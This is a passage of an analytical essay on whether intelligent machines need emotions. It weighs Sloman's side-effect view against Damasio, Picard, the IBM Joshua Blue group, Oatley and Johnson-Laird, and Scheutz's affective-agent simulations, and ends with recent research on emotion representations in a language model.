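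Somatic markers may count as emotions under Sloman's own definition, which covers modulating other processes as well as disrupting them. A marker that steers a player away from a dangerous deck arguably modulates other processes in this way. If so, some emotions in Sloman's sense would be part of good decision-making. He never denied that emotions can be useful, which is a weaker claim than that they are necessary. His 2001 paper gives sexual passion and aggression in defense of a nest as examples of useful emotions.

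Sloman's best argument that intelligence does not require emotions is that other mechanisms could do what Damasio's markers do. He agreed with Damasio and Picard that many problems have too many possibilities to examine one by one, and that quick pattern recognition helps to decide which to explore. But he pointed out that AI researchers had accepted this for years, and that such mechanisms can work "without generating any emotions". A chess program, for instance, uses a quick score to discard weak moves. This narrows its search much as Damasio thought feelings do, but hardly anyone would call the scores emotions.

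A defender of Damasio could reply that chess is too easy a case, because a chess program has one goal and can put every move on the same scale. Elliot had to weigh his time against his convenience and other people's patience, and there may be no common scale for these. This shows only that an agent in Elliot's position needs some quick way to weigh different concerns. If Damasio's supporters call any such mechanism an emotion, their claim comes close to the truism. If they insist that it must involve a bodily feeling, real or simulated, they need to explain why nothing else would work, and the evidence from the patients doesn't explain that.

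### How readers misunderstood the 1981 paper

In 2004, Sloman blamed the misreading of his paper with Croucher on "wishful thinkers" who wanted emotions to be more important than anyone had realized. The inference he rejected goes like this:

1. Intelligence requires a certain mechanism.
2. That mechanism can produce emotional states as a side effect.
3. Therefore, intelligence requires emotional states.

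The conclusion doesn't follow. A car engine has to burn fuel, which produces waste heat, but the car doesn't need that heat to move.

The misunderstanding is easy to make, because if an intelligent robot can't avoid being capable of emotion, then a robot that is incapable of emotion can't be intelligent, at least in the kind of world that Sloman and Croucher described. In that sense, the *capacity* for emotion is necessary, but only because it comes with the mechanisms that intelligence requires.

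Picard wrote in her introduction that, according to some scientists, a system with finite resources in a complex and unpredictable environment naturally develops a "need for emotions". Sloman and Croucher had started from almost the same premises, but concluded that emotions would be possible, not that they would be needed. Picard may have had other researchers in mind, since some did argue that emotions help an agent manage its many concerns.

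### The exchange in AI Magazine

Sloman reviewed Picard's *Affective Computing* for AI Magazine in 1999, and Picard, who thought he had misunderstood parts of her book, replied in the same issue. He later cited the review as one of the places where he had explained the flaw in Damasio's reasoning, which Picard had relied on. The review also discussed tertiary emotions, which Sloman thought Damasio and Picard had left out by discussing only primary and secondary ones. The omission affects the brain evidence because Sloman thought frontal-lobe damage might remove tertiary emotions in particular.

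They also disagreed about machines that detect emotions. In 2004, Sloman wrote that a neural network trained to label faces "happy" or "sad" doesn't understand what happiness and sadness are. His theory gives another reason for doubt, because if different architectures can produce the same behavior, a face can't fully reveal the state behind it. A frown could come from brief annoyance or from months of jealousy.

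In *Affective computing challenges* (2003), Picard addressed a related criticism, that people express emotion too variably for a computer to recognize it. She answered that a computer should ideally recognize emotion as well as a person does, and that people do this well in some cases and badly in others. In one survey, three-quarters of computer users admitted to swearing at their computers, and most people would easily recognize this as emotion.

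Picard's answer is reasonable for a machine that only has to be helpful. The piano tutor doesn't need to know whether its pupil's distress is a primary or a tertiary emotion. Picard also recognized that an expression doesn't reveal its cause. If the pupil looks upset but is playing all the right notes, she suggested, the music may be a moving requiem or the piano may have a sticky key, and the tutor may have to ask. But her answer doesn't address Sloman's complaint about understanding, because a detector could match human accuracy and still have no concept of what it was detecting.

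### Shallow and deep models

Sloman's distinction between shallow and deep models helps explain what kind of machine each of them was interested in. In a shallow model, such as the program with a variable named "angry", a fairly simple rule connects the input to the output. A deep model reproduces the mechanisms that cause anger, so it should also explain how anger differs from related states and what would happen if part of the architecture were missing.

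Sloman compared this with chemistry. People once identified salt and water by how they looked and behaved, and later by their atomic structure. The structural definitions were harder to test at first, but they explained far more. He hoped a theory of mental architecture would provide similar definitions for words like "emotion".

Sloman objected to shallow models of emotion only when people presented the programs as if they really were sad or surprised. He had made one himself, in which simulated robots could be glum, surprised, neutral or happy, and his students extended it to learn programming. He thought such models were fine for computer games and other entertainment, and might make computers less intimidating for inexperienced users. Building an inadequate model can also teach researchers what a better one would need.

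By this standard, much of what Picard wanted from computers could be shallow. A tutoring program can respond helpfully to a student's frustration using learned associations between expressions and good teaching decisions, without being frustrated itself. Her proposal that computers should sometimes "have" emotions would require more than adding a variable called "fear" to a program. Sloman wrote in 2001 that existing AI systems did not yet really want anything or care whether they succeeded.

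## Side effect or working part: the points of disagreement and the evidence

Sloman expected emotional states to arise in an intelligent robot without any component designed to produce them. In *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, the IBM researchers Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002) praised his layered architecture but thought it incomplete, and "perhaps ultimately unworkable", unless emotion played a more active part in guiding thought.

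### The case for an emotion mechanism

Alvarado and colleagues wanted an emotion mechanism to do four jobs:

- coordinate the system's activity across its layers
- allow flexible responses to new situations
- help the system learn from experience what things mean
- let the system acquire new goals and act on them

Alvarado and colleagues argued mainly that a signal reaching every part of the system would save the designer work. A complex mind has too many processes for a designer to foresee every conflict between them, and without a general mechanism the designer would have to write a separate response to each conflict. They conceded that Sloman was right to ask what emotion adds once a designer has specified all the responses by hand, so their case is about systems that learn.

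They were designing such a system, called Joshua Blue. Its mind is a network of concepts, and activity, which they call "interest", spreads from one concept to another. Valence and arousal control the spread. Valence is how good or bad something is. Each concept has a valence, and the system's overall valence is a kind of mood. Interest flows more easily to concepts that match the mood, so Joshua in a bad mood would tend to recall bad experiences, as people do. Arousal makes concepts more likely to reach consciousness and controls how widely interest spreads.

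Joshua starts with only two motives, to seek pleasure and to avoid pain. Its designers left out formal logic because babies aren't born with it, and expected language and planning to develop through experience. They reported no experiments, so Joshua illustrates what an emotion mechanism might look like but isn't evidence that a mind needs one.

They also expected Sloman's secondary and tertiary emotions to emerge from Joshua's experience rather than from dedicated components. This makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears. Both sides think infatuation needs no module of its own, but they disagree about whether it requires an underlying emotion mechanism.

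Part of the IBM criticism rests on a misreading. Alvarado and colleagues took Sloman to believe that emotion, being a by-product, has no direct causal role in thought or behavior. But on Sloman's definition, a state counts as an emotion only if it disturbs other processes or is disposed to do so. A side effect can have effects of its own, as thrashing does when it slows a computer down.

They also objected to his claim that tertiary emotions can occur without bodily changes. They pointed out that guilt comes with a stress response and that people become physically aroused when two of their goals conflict. This is a fair point about people, but it doesn't show whether a robot with conflicting goals would need anything similar.

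Their observation about good moods is harder to answer. They cited the psychologist Alice Isen, who linked pleasant states with wider attention, looser associations, more creativity and better problem-solving. Alarms and conflicts between motives don't explain this well, because nothing has gone wrong or needs interrupting when a cheerful person has a good idea.

Sloman's distinction between moods and emotions offers a partial answer. A designer who adopts it can give a robot a mechanism for good and bad moods without calling it an emotion mechanism, and Joshua's valence would be one such mechanism. But classifying good moods separately doesn't explain why they help people solve problems. It also doesn't explain how a system that learns from experience comes to value the right things, which mattered most to the IBM group.

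### Emotions as modes of the whole system

In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (1987), the psychologists Oatley and Johnson-Laird had already argued that emotions have a function. They cited Sloman's paper with Croucher as presenting one of several theories in which emotions accompany conflicts between goals. They agreed about the conflicts, but denied that emotions are "just inco-ordinations or side effects".

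In their theory, the mind consists of many partly independent processors, each with its own goal. Most signals between processors carry a specific message, such as a description of the world or a request to start a procedure. Emotion signals are cruder and carry no message. They spread through the whole system and put it into one of a few modes, switching some processors on and others off. Suppose you are watching television alone in the house and hear a door open. The fright interrupts you, prepares you to escape, and then keeps you watchful for a while.

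Oatley and Johnson-Laird proposed five basic modes, each for a kind of event that comes up again and again when people carry out plans:

| Mode | What has happened | What the mode prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Subgoals are going well | Continue, with small adjustments |
| Sadness | A major plan has failed, or a goal is lost | Do nothing, or look for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens self-preservation | Stop, watch carefully or escape |
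| Anger | Something blocks the current plan | Try harder or attack |
| Disgust | Something tastes bad | Reject it or withdraw |

A mode is more flexible than a reflex. A frightened mammal can choose between freezing, fleeing and fighting, while an insect responds to a particular cue with a particular action. The theory also includes happiness, which the IBM group thought Sloman had failed to include. But "carry on" doesn't explain Isen's findings about creativity either.

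The evidence for the five modes came mainly from studies in which people in different cultures recognized the same emotions in faces. Those studies suggest that some emotional reactions are universal, but they can't show that a global signal produces them. Oatley and Johnson-Laird acknowledged that researchers couldn't fully specify how the system worked without simulating it.

They also explained how a side effect can turn into a working part. Chemical control systems in the body tend to oscillate because they respond late, and evolution later put these oscillations to use as biological clocks. Emotions could have a similar history. If so, Sloman might be right that anger would be a side effect in the first robots to have it, but wrong about people, whose ancestors had millions of years to evolve uses for it.

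### Do alarms make some emotions useful work?

An emotion signal of this kind is very close to what Sloman called an alarm, since both are fast, crude and able to redirect the whole system. This raises a problem about whether his view is consistent:

1. A robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs alarms.
2. When an alarm interrupts other work, the robot is in an emotional state, according to the 2005 definition.
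3. The purpose of an alarm is to interrupt other work.

At least some emotional states therefore consist of a useful mechanism performing its function, so they aren't side effects in the sense that thrashing is.

In their 2005 chapter, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz conceded that alarms, and the states they produce, can be useful, but denied that this makes emotions necessary. One of their arguments was that no task strictly requires emotions, because a machine without them could produce the same behavior. Their example was a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and uses a table to determine its action and next state from its current state and input. In principle, such a machine could behave exactly like a robot that has alarms. But it would have no separate part that detects trouble and disturbs the others, so it would have no emotions in their sense.

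Scheutz (2002) similarly argued in *Agents with or without Emotions?* that a programmer can build a robot that moves from a state called "disappointment" to one called "sadness", but that if these are only the states of a finite automaton, they do not resemble the human states with those names.

The argument is valid but proves little about robots that anyone could build. A robot with 1,000 bits of memory has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so nobody could write out the table. Sloman dismissed minds made entirely of stored responses as too big, and the same objection applies here.

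The chapter's other case is a robot that can think through every emergency before it has to act, and so needs no alarms. Alarms are useful because careful thought is slow, so the need for them depends on how fast a robot thinks compared with how fast its world changes. But the 1981 argument is about robots that can't think this fast, so the case doesn't show that they could manage without alarms. Beaudoin and Sloman also argued that better technology would never remove the limits completely.

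Sloman could reply that surviving emergencies is different from being intelligent. A machine that proves theorems in a quiet room needs no alarm and may be highly intelligent. This seems right, but it narrows his claim, because a robot with ordinary limits in a dangerous world will in practice need some primary emotions as part of how it copes. The claim that emotions are side effects works much better for tertiary emotions like infatuation, since no mechanism has the function of making someone lose control of their attention.

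Scheutz made nearly this distinction in 2002. He described some affective states as ways to control an agent that use few resources when time or memory is short, and separately described tertiary emotions as a possible by-product of other mechanisms. He added that, if this is right, there will never be a robot like Commander Data from *Star Trek*, who has human-like higher thought but can't have the emotions that come with it.

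Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, went further than Sloman. In her commentary on the 1996 paper about grief, which Beaudoin quotes at length, she took the paper's message to be that a complex mind with conflicting motives in a changing world needs emotions to control and schedule its activities. She welcomed this message and hoped it would stop psychologists from treating emotion as marginal to intelligence.

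Boden's reading is the one Sloman complained about, but it isn't careless. She used "emotion", as Simon had, for the mechanisms that determine what gets attention, and Sloman would agree that those mechanisms are essential. He used the word for states in which the mechanisms disturb other work, as grief can for months without scheduling anything useful. Beaudoin's own summary distinguishes these states from the mechanisms that produce them. He writes that perturbance is "not an optional feature of mind", but also that it emerges from architectures with competing motives and flexible control.

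### Simulated agents with and without affect

Even if no task strictly requires emotion, a designer can still ask when it is worth including. Scheutz studied this question for about a decade, mostly using simulated animals, and summarized the results in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*.

The agents live on an unlimited flat surface, where they must find food to survive and reproduce. In each cycle, every agent senses its surroundings and chooses an action, and then all of them act at once. Food is often scarce, so two agents may go after the same item and must either fight over it or leave. Scheutz usually measured success by how many agents of each kind were still alive after many generations, averaged over many starting arrangements.

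The things around an agent pull it towards them or push it away. The strength of each pull is fixed in a simple reactive agent, but in an affective agent it changes with the agent's internal state, so the pull of food grows as energy falls. Scheutz called this state "hunger-like" because of what it does. A "fear-like" state similarly builds up as the agent meets threats and pushes it away from them. The third kind of agent could plan routes to food.

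Scheutz's *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments* and later studies let mutation change how agents used these internal signals. Hunger-like and thirst-like states evolved under many conditions. According to his later summary, fear-like states were also likely to evolve, but anger-like states, which would drive an agent toward others, were not. Simple planning was not worthwhile, especially once he accounted for the extra processing it required. Groups did significantly better when their members honestly showed how afraid they were than when they gave no sign.

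But in the contests over food, agents with affect did worse than agents that kept a tally of how often they had won or lost and used it to decide who should get the next item. More of these "adaptive rational agents", as Scheutz called them, survived than of any other kind, including agents with a general tendency to be anxious or to seek conflict. They also did better than agents that feared their own kind and attacked others, at every strength of fear and aggression that he tried.

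Scheutz argued that performance alone is the wrong measure, because the point of affect may be to make fairly good decisions with few resources. He proposed dividing an agent's performance by the resources needed to run its architecture. If one chess program wins 90 games using 900 units of computing, and another wins 60 using 100, the second scores 0.6 and the first 0.1, although the second loses more often. This measure makes sense for an animal that has to find the energy to run its brain, but not for someone who needs to win a particular game. Most of his experiments used a rough overall figure for resources, and he wanted to repeat them with a more detailed one.

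He gave a more precise example of cheap decision-making with a robot that is considering whether to ask for directions in a noisy place. The robot's mood consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for positive affect (*P*) and one for negative affect (*N*). Each failure raises *N* by a fixed fraction of the distance left to 1, each success does the same for *P*, and both slowly fade. The robot then estimates the value of asking as

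(1 + *P*² − *N*²) × *pb* − *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *b* the benefit and *c* the cost. Take *p* = 0.5, *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, and ignore fading. In a neutral mood, asking is worth 3. If each failure closes half the remaining distance to 1, the value falls to 1.75 after one failure, 0.19 after two and −0.83 after three, so the robot gives up. If each failure closes only a tenth of the distance, it keeps asking until the fifteenth failure.

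The mood also works as a crude memory. A robot that failed recently will give up sooner next time, even though it has stored no record of the failure. But failures at unrelated tasks also lower the mood, which makes the robot too pessimistic about asking. Scheutz called such mechanisms a "better-than-nothing stand-in" for accurate information. The successful agents in the food contests also relied on a memory of wins and losses, but theirs covered only the contests.

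These results support the idea that simple affect can be a working part. The agents' hunger, fear and mood all have their own mechanisms and often help. The results don't support the stronger claim that an agent needs affect, since a simple tally did better in the contests. They also leave the 1981 argument mostly untested, because agents that only forage and fight have no elaborate trains of thought that an insistent motive could disrupt.

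### Emotion patterns in language models

Language models are a different kind of test, because they are capable systems whose designers did not set out to build an emotion mechanism. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has patterns of internal activity that represent particular emotions.

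These patterns, called emotion vectors, become active when the model processes text about a character who has the corresponding emotion. They also respond to the conversation itself. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an introduction to the work for general readers, gives the example of a user who describes an increasingly dangerous situation while the emotion vectors track the danger. When another user wrote that everything was terrible, a "loving" vector became active before and during the model's sympathetic reply.

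The researchers also tested whether the patterns affect behavior. When they strengthened vectors for positive emotions, a method called steering, the model's preferences changed, so the patterns do more than label emotions in a text. The commentary *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament* explains the researchers' term, "functional emotions", as internal states that serve some of the functions emotions serve in people, without being proof of inner experience.

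Whether these patterns are emotions in Sloman's sense depends partly on how strictly we read the 2005 definition. A pattern that responds to danger and changes what the model does might count as detecting an abnormal situation and modulating other processes. But the definition is broad enough to include an overheating laptop, so meeting it would not tell us much. It is more useful to ask where the patterns come from.

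Sloman's account would trace any emotions in a language model to motives competing for limited capacity. Anthropic's explanation is that training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like characteristics, and the model may develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology as a result. Learning from human writing would have much the same effect, because an angry character speaks and acts differently from a calm one, and a model that represents anger will be better at predicting what comes next.

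The findings fit this explanation better. A vector that becomes active when a character in a story is frightened reflects what the text is about, and it can become active without any threat to the model's own motives. A model answering one person's question also has little need for an interrupt system, since no new message can reach it until it has finished. An agent that works on a long task while urgent messages keep arriving would be much more like Sloman's robot.

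Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by giving an agent of that kind more tasks and less time while keeping the emotional content of its messages the same. If the patterns come only from human text, they should depend mostly on what the messages are about. If Sloman's mechanism also operates, unfinished tasks should interrupt the agent's other work more often as the load rises, even when all the messages are bland. Such a result would be evidence about the agent's architecture rather than about people. Stanford's Luo Lab, commenting on the Anthropic study, called it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

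Language models count against one of the IBM group's expectations. Alvarado and colleagues thought that a system could acquire meaning without a designer specifying it only if emotion structured its experience. Language models learned to use language well without a built-in valence or arousal mechanism. A defender of the IBM view could answer that the models learned from the writing of people who had emotions, and that this writing already reflected what mattered to them. Developers also train models further by rewarding some responses over others, which is a little like Joshua's pleasure and pain.

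The models' abilities don't show that intelligence can exist without emotion, either. Their designers didn't add an emotion module, but training may have produced something that does part of the same job. Steering shows that the emotion vectors can influence a model's choices. To learn whether the model needs them to choose well, researchers would have to suppress the vectors and check whether it still made good decisions on tasks that have nothing to do with emotion.
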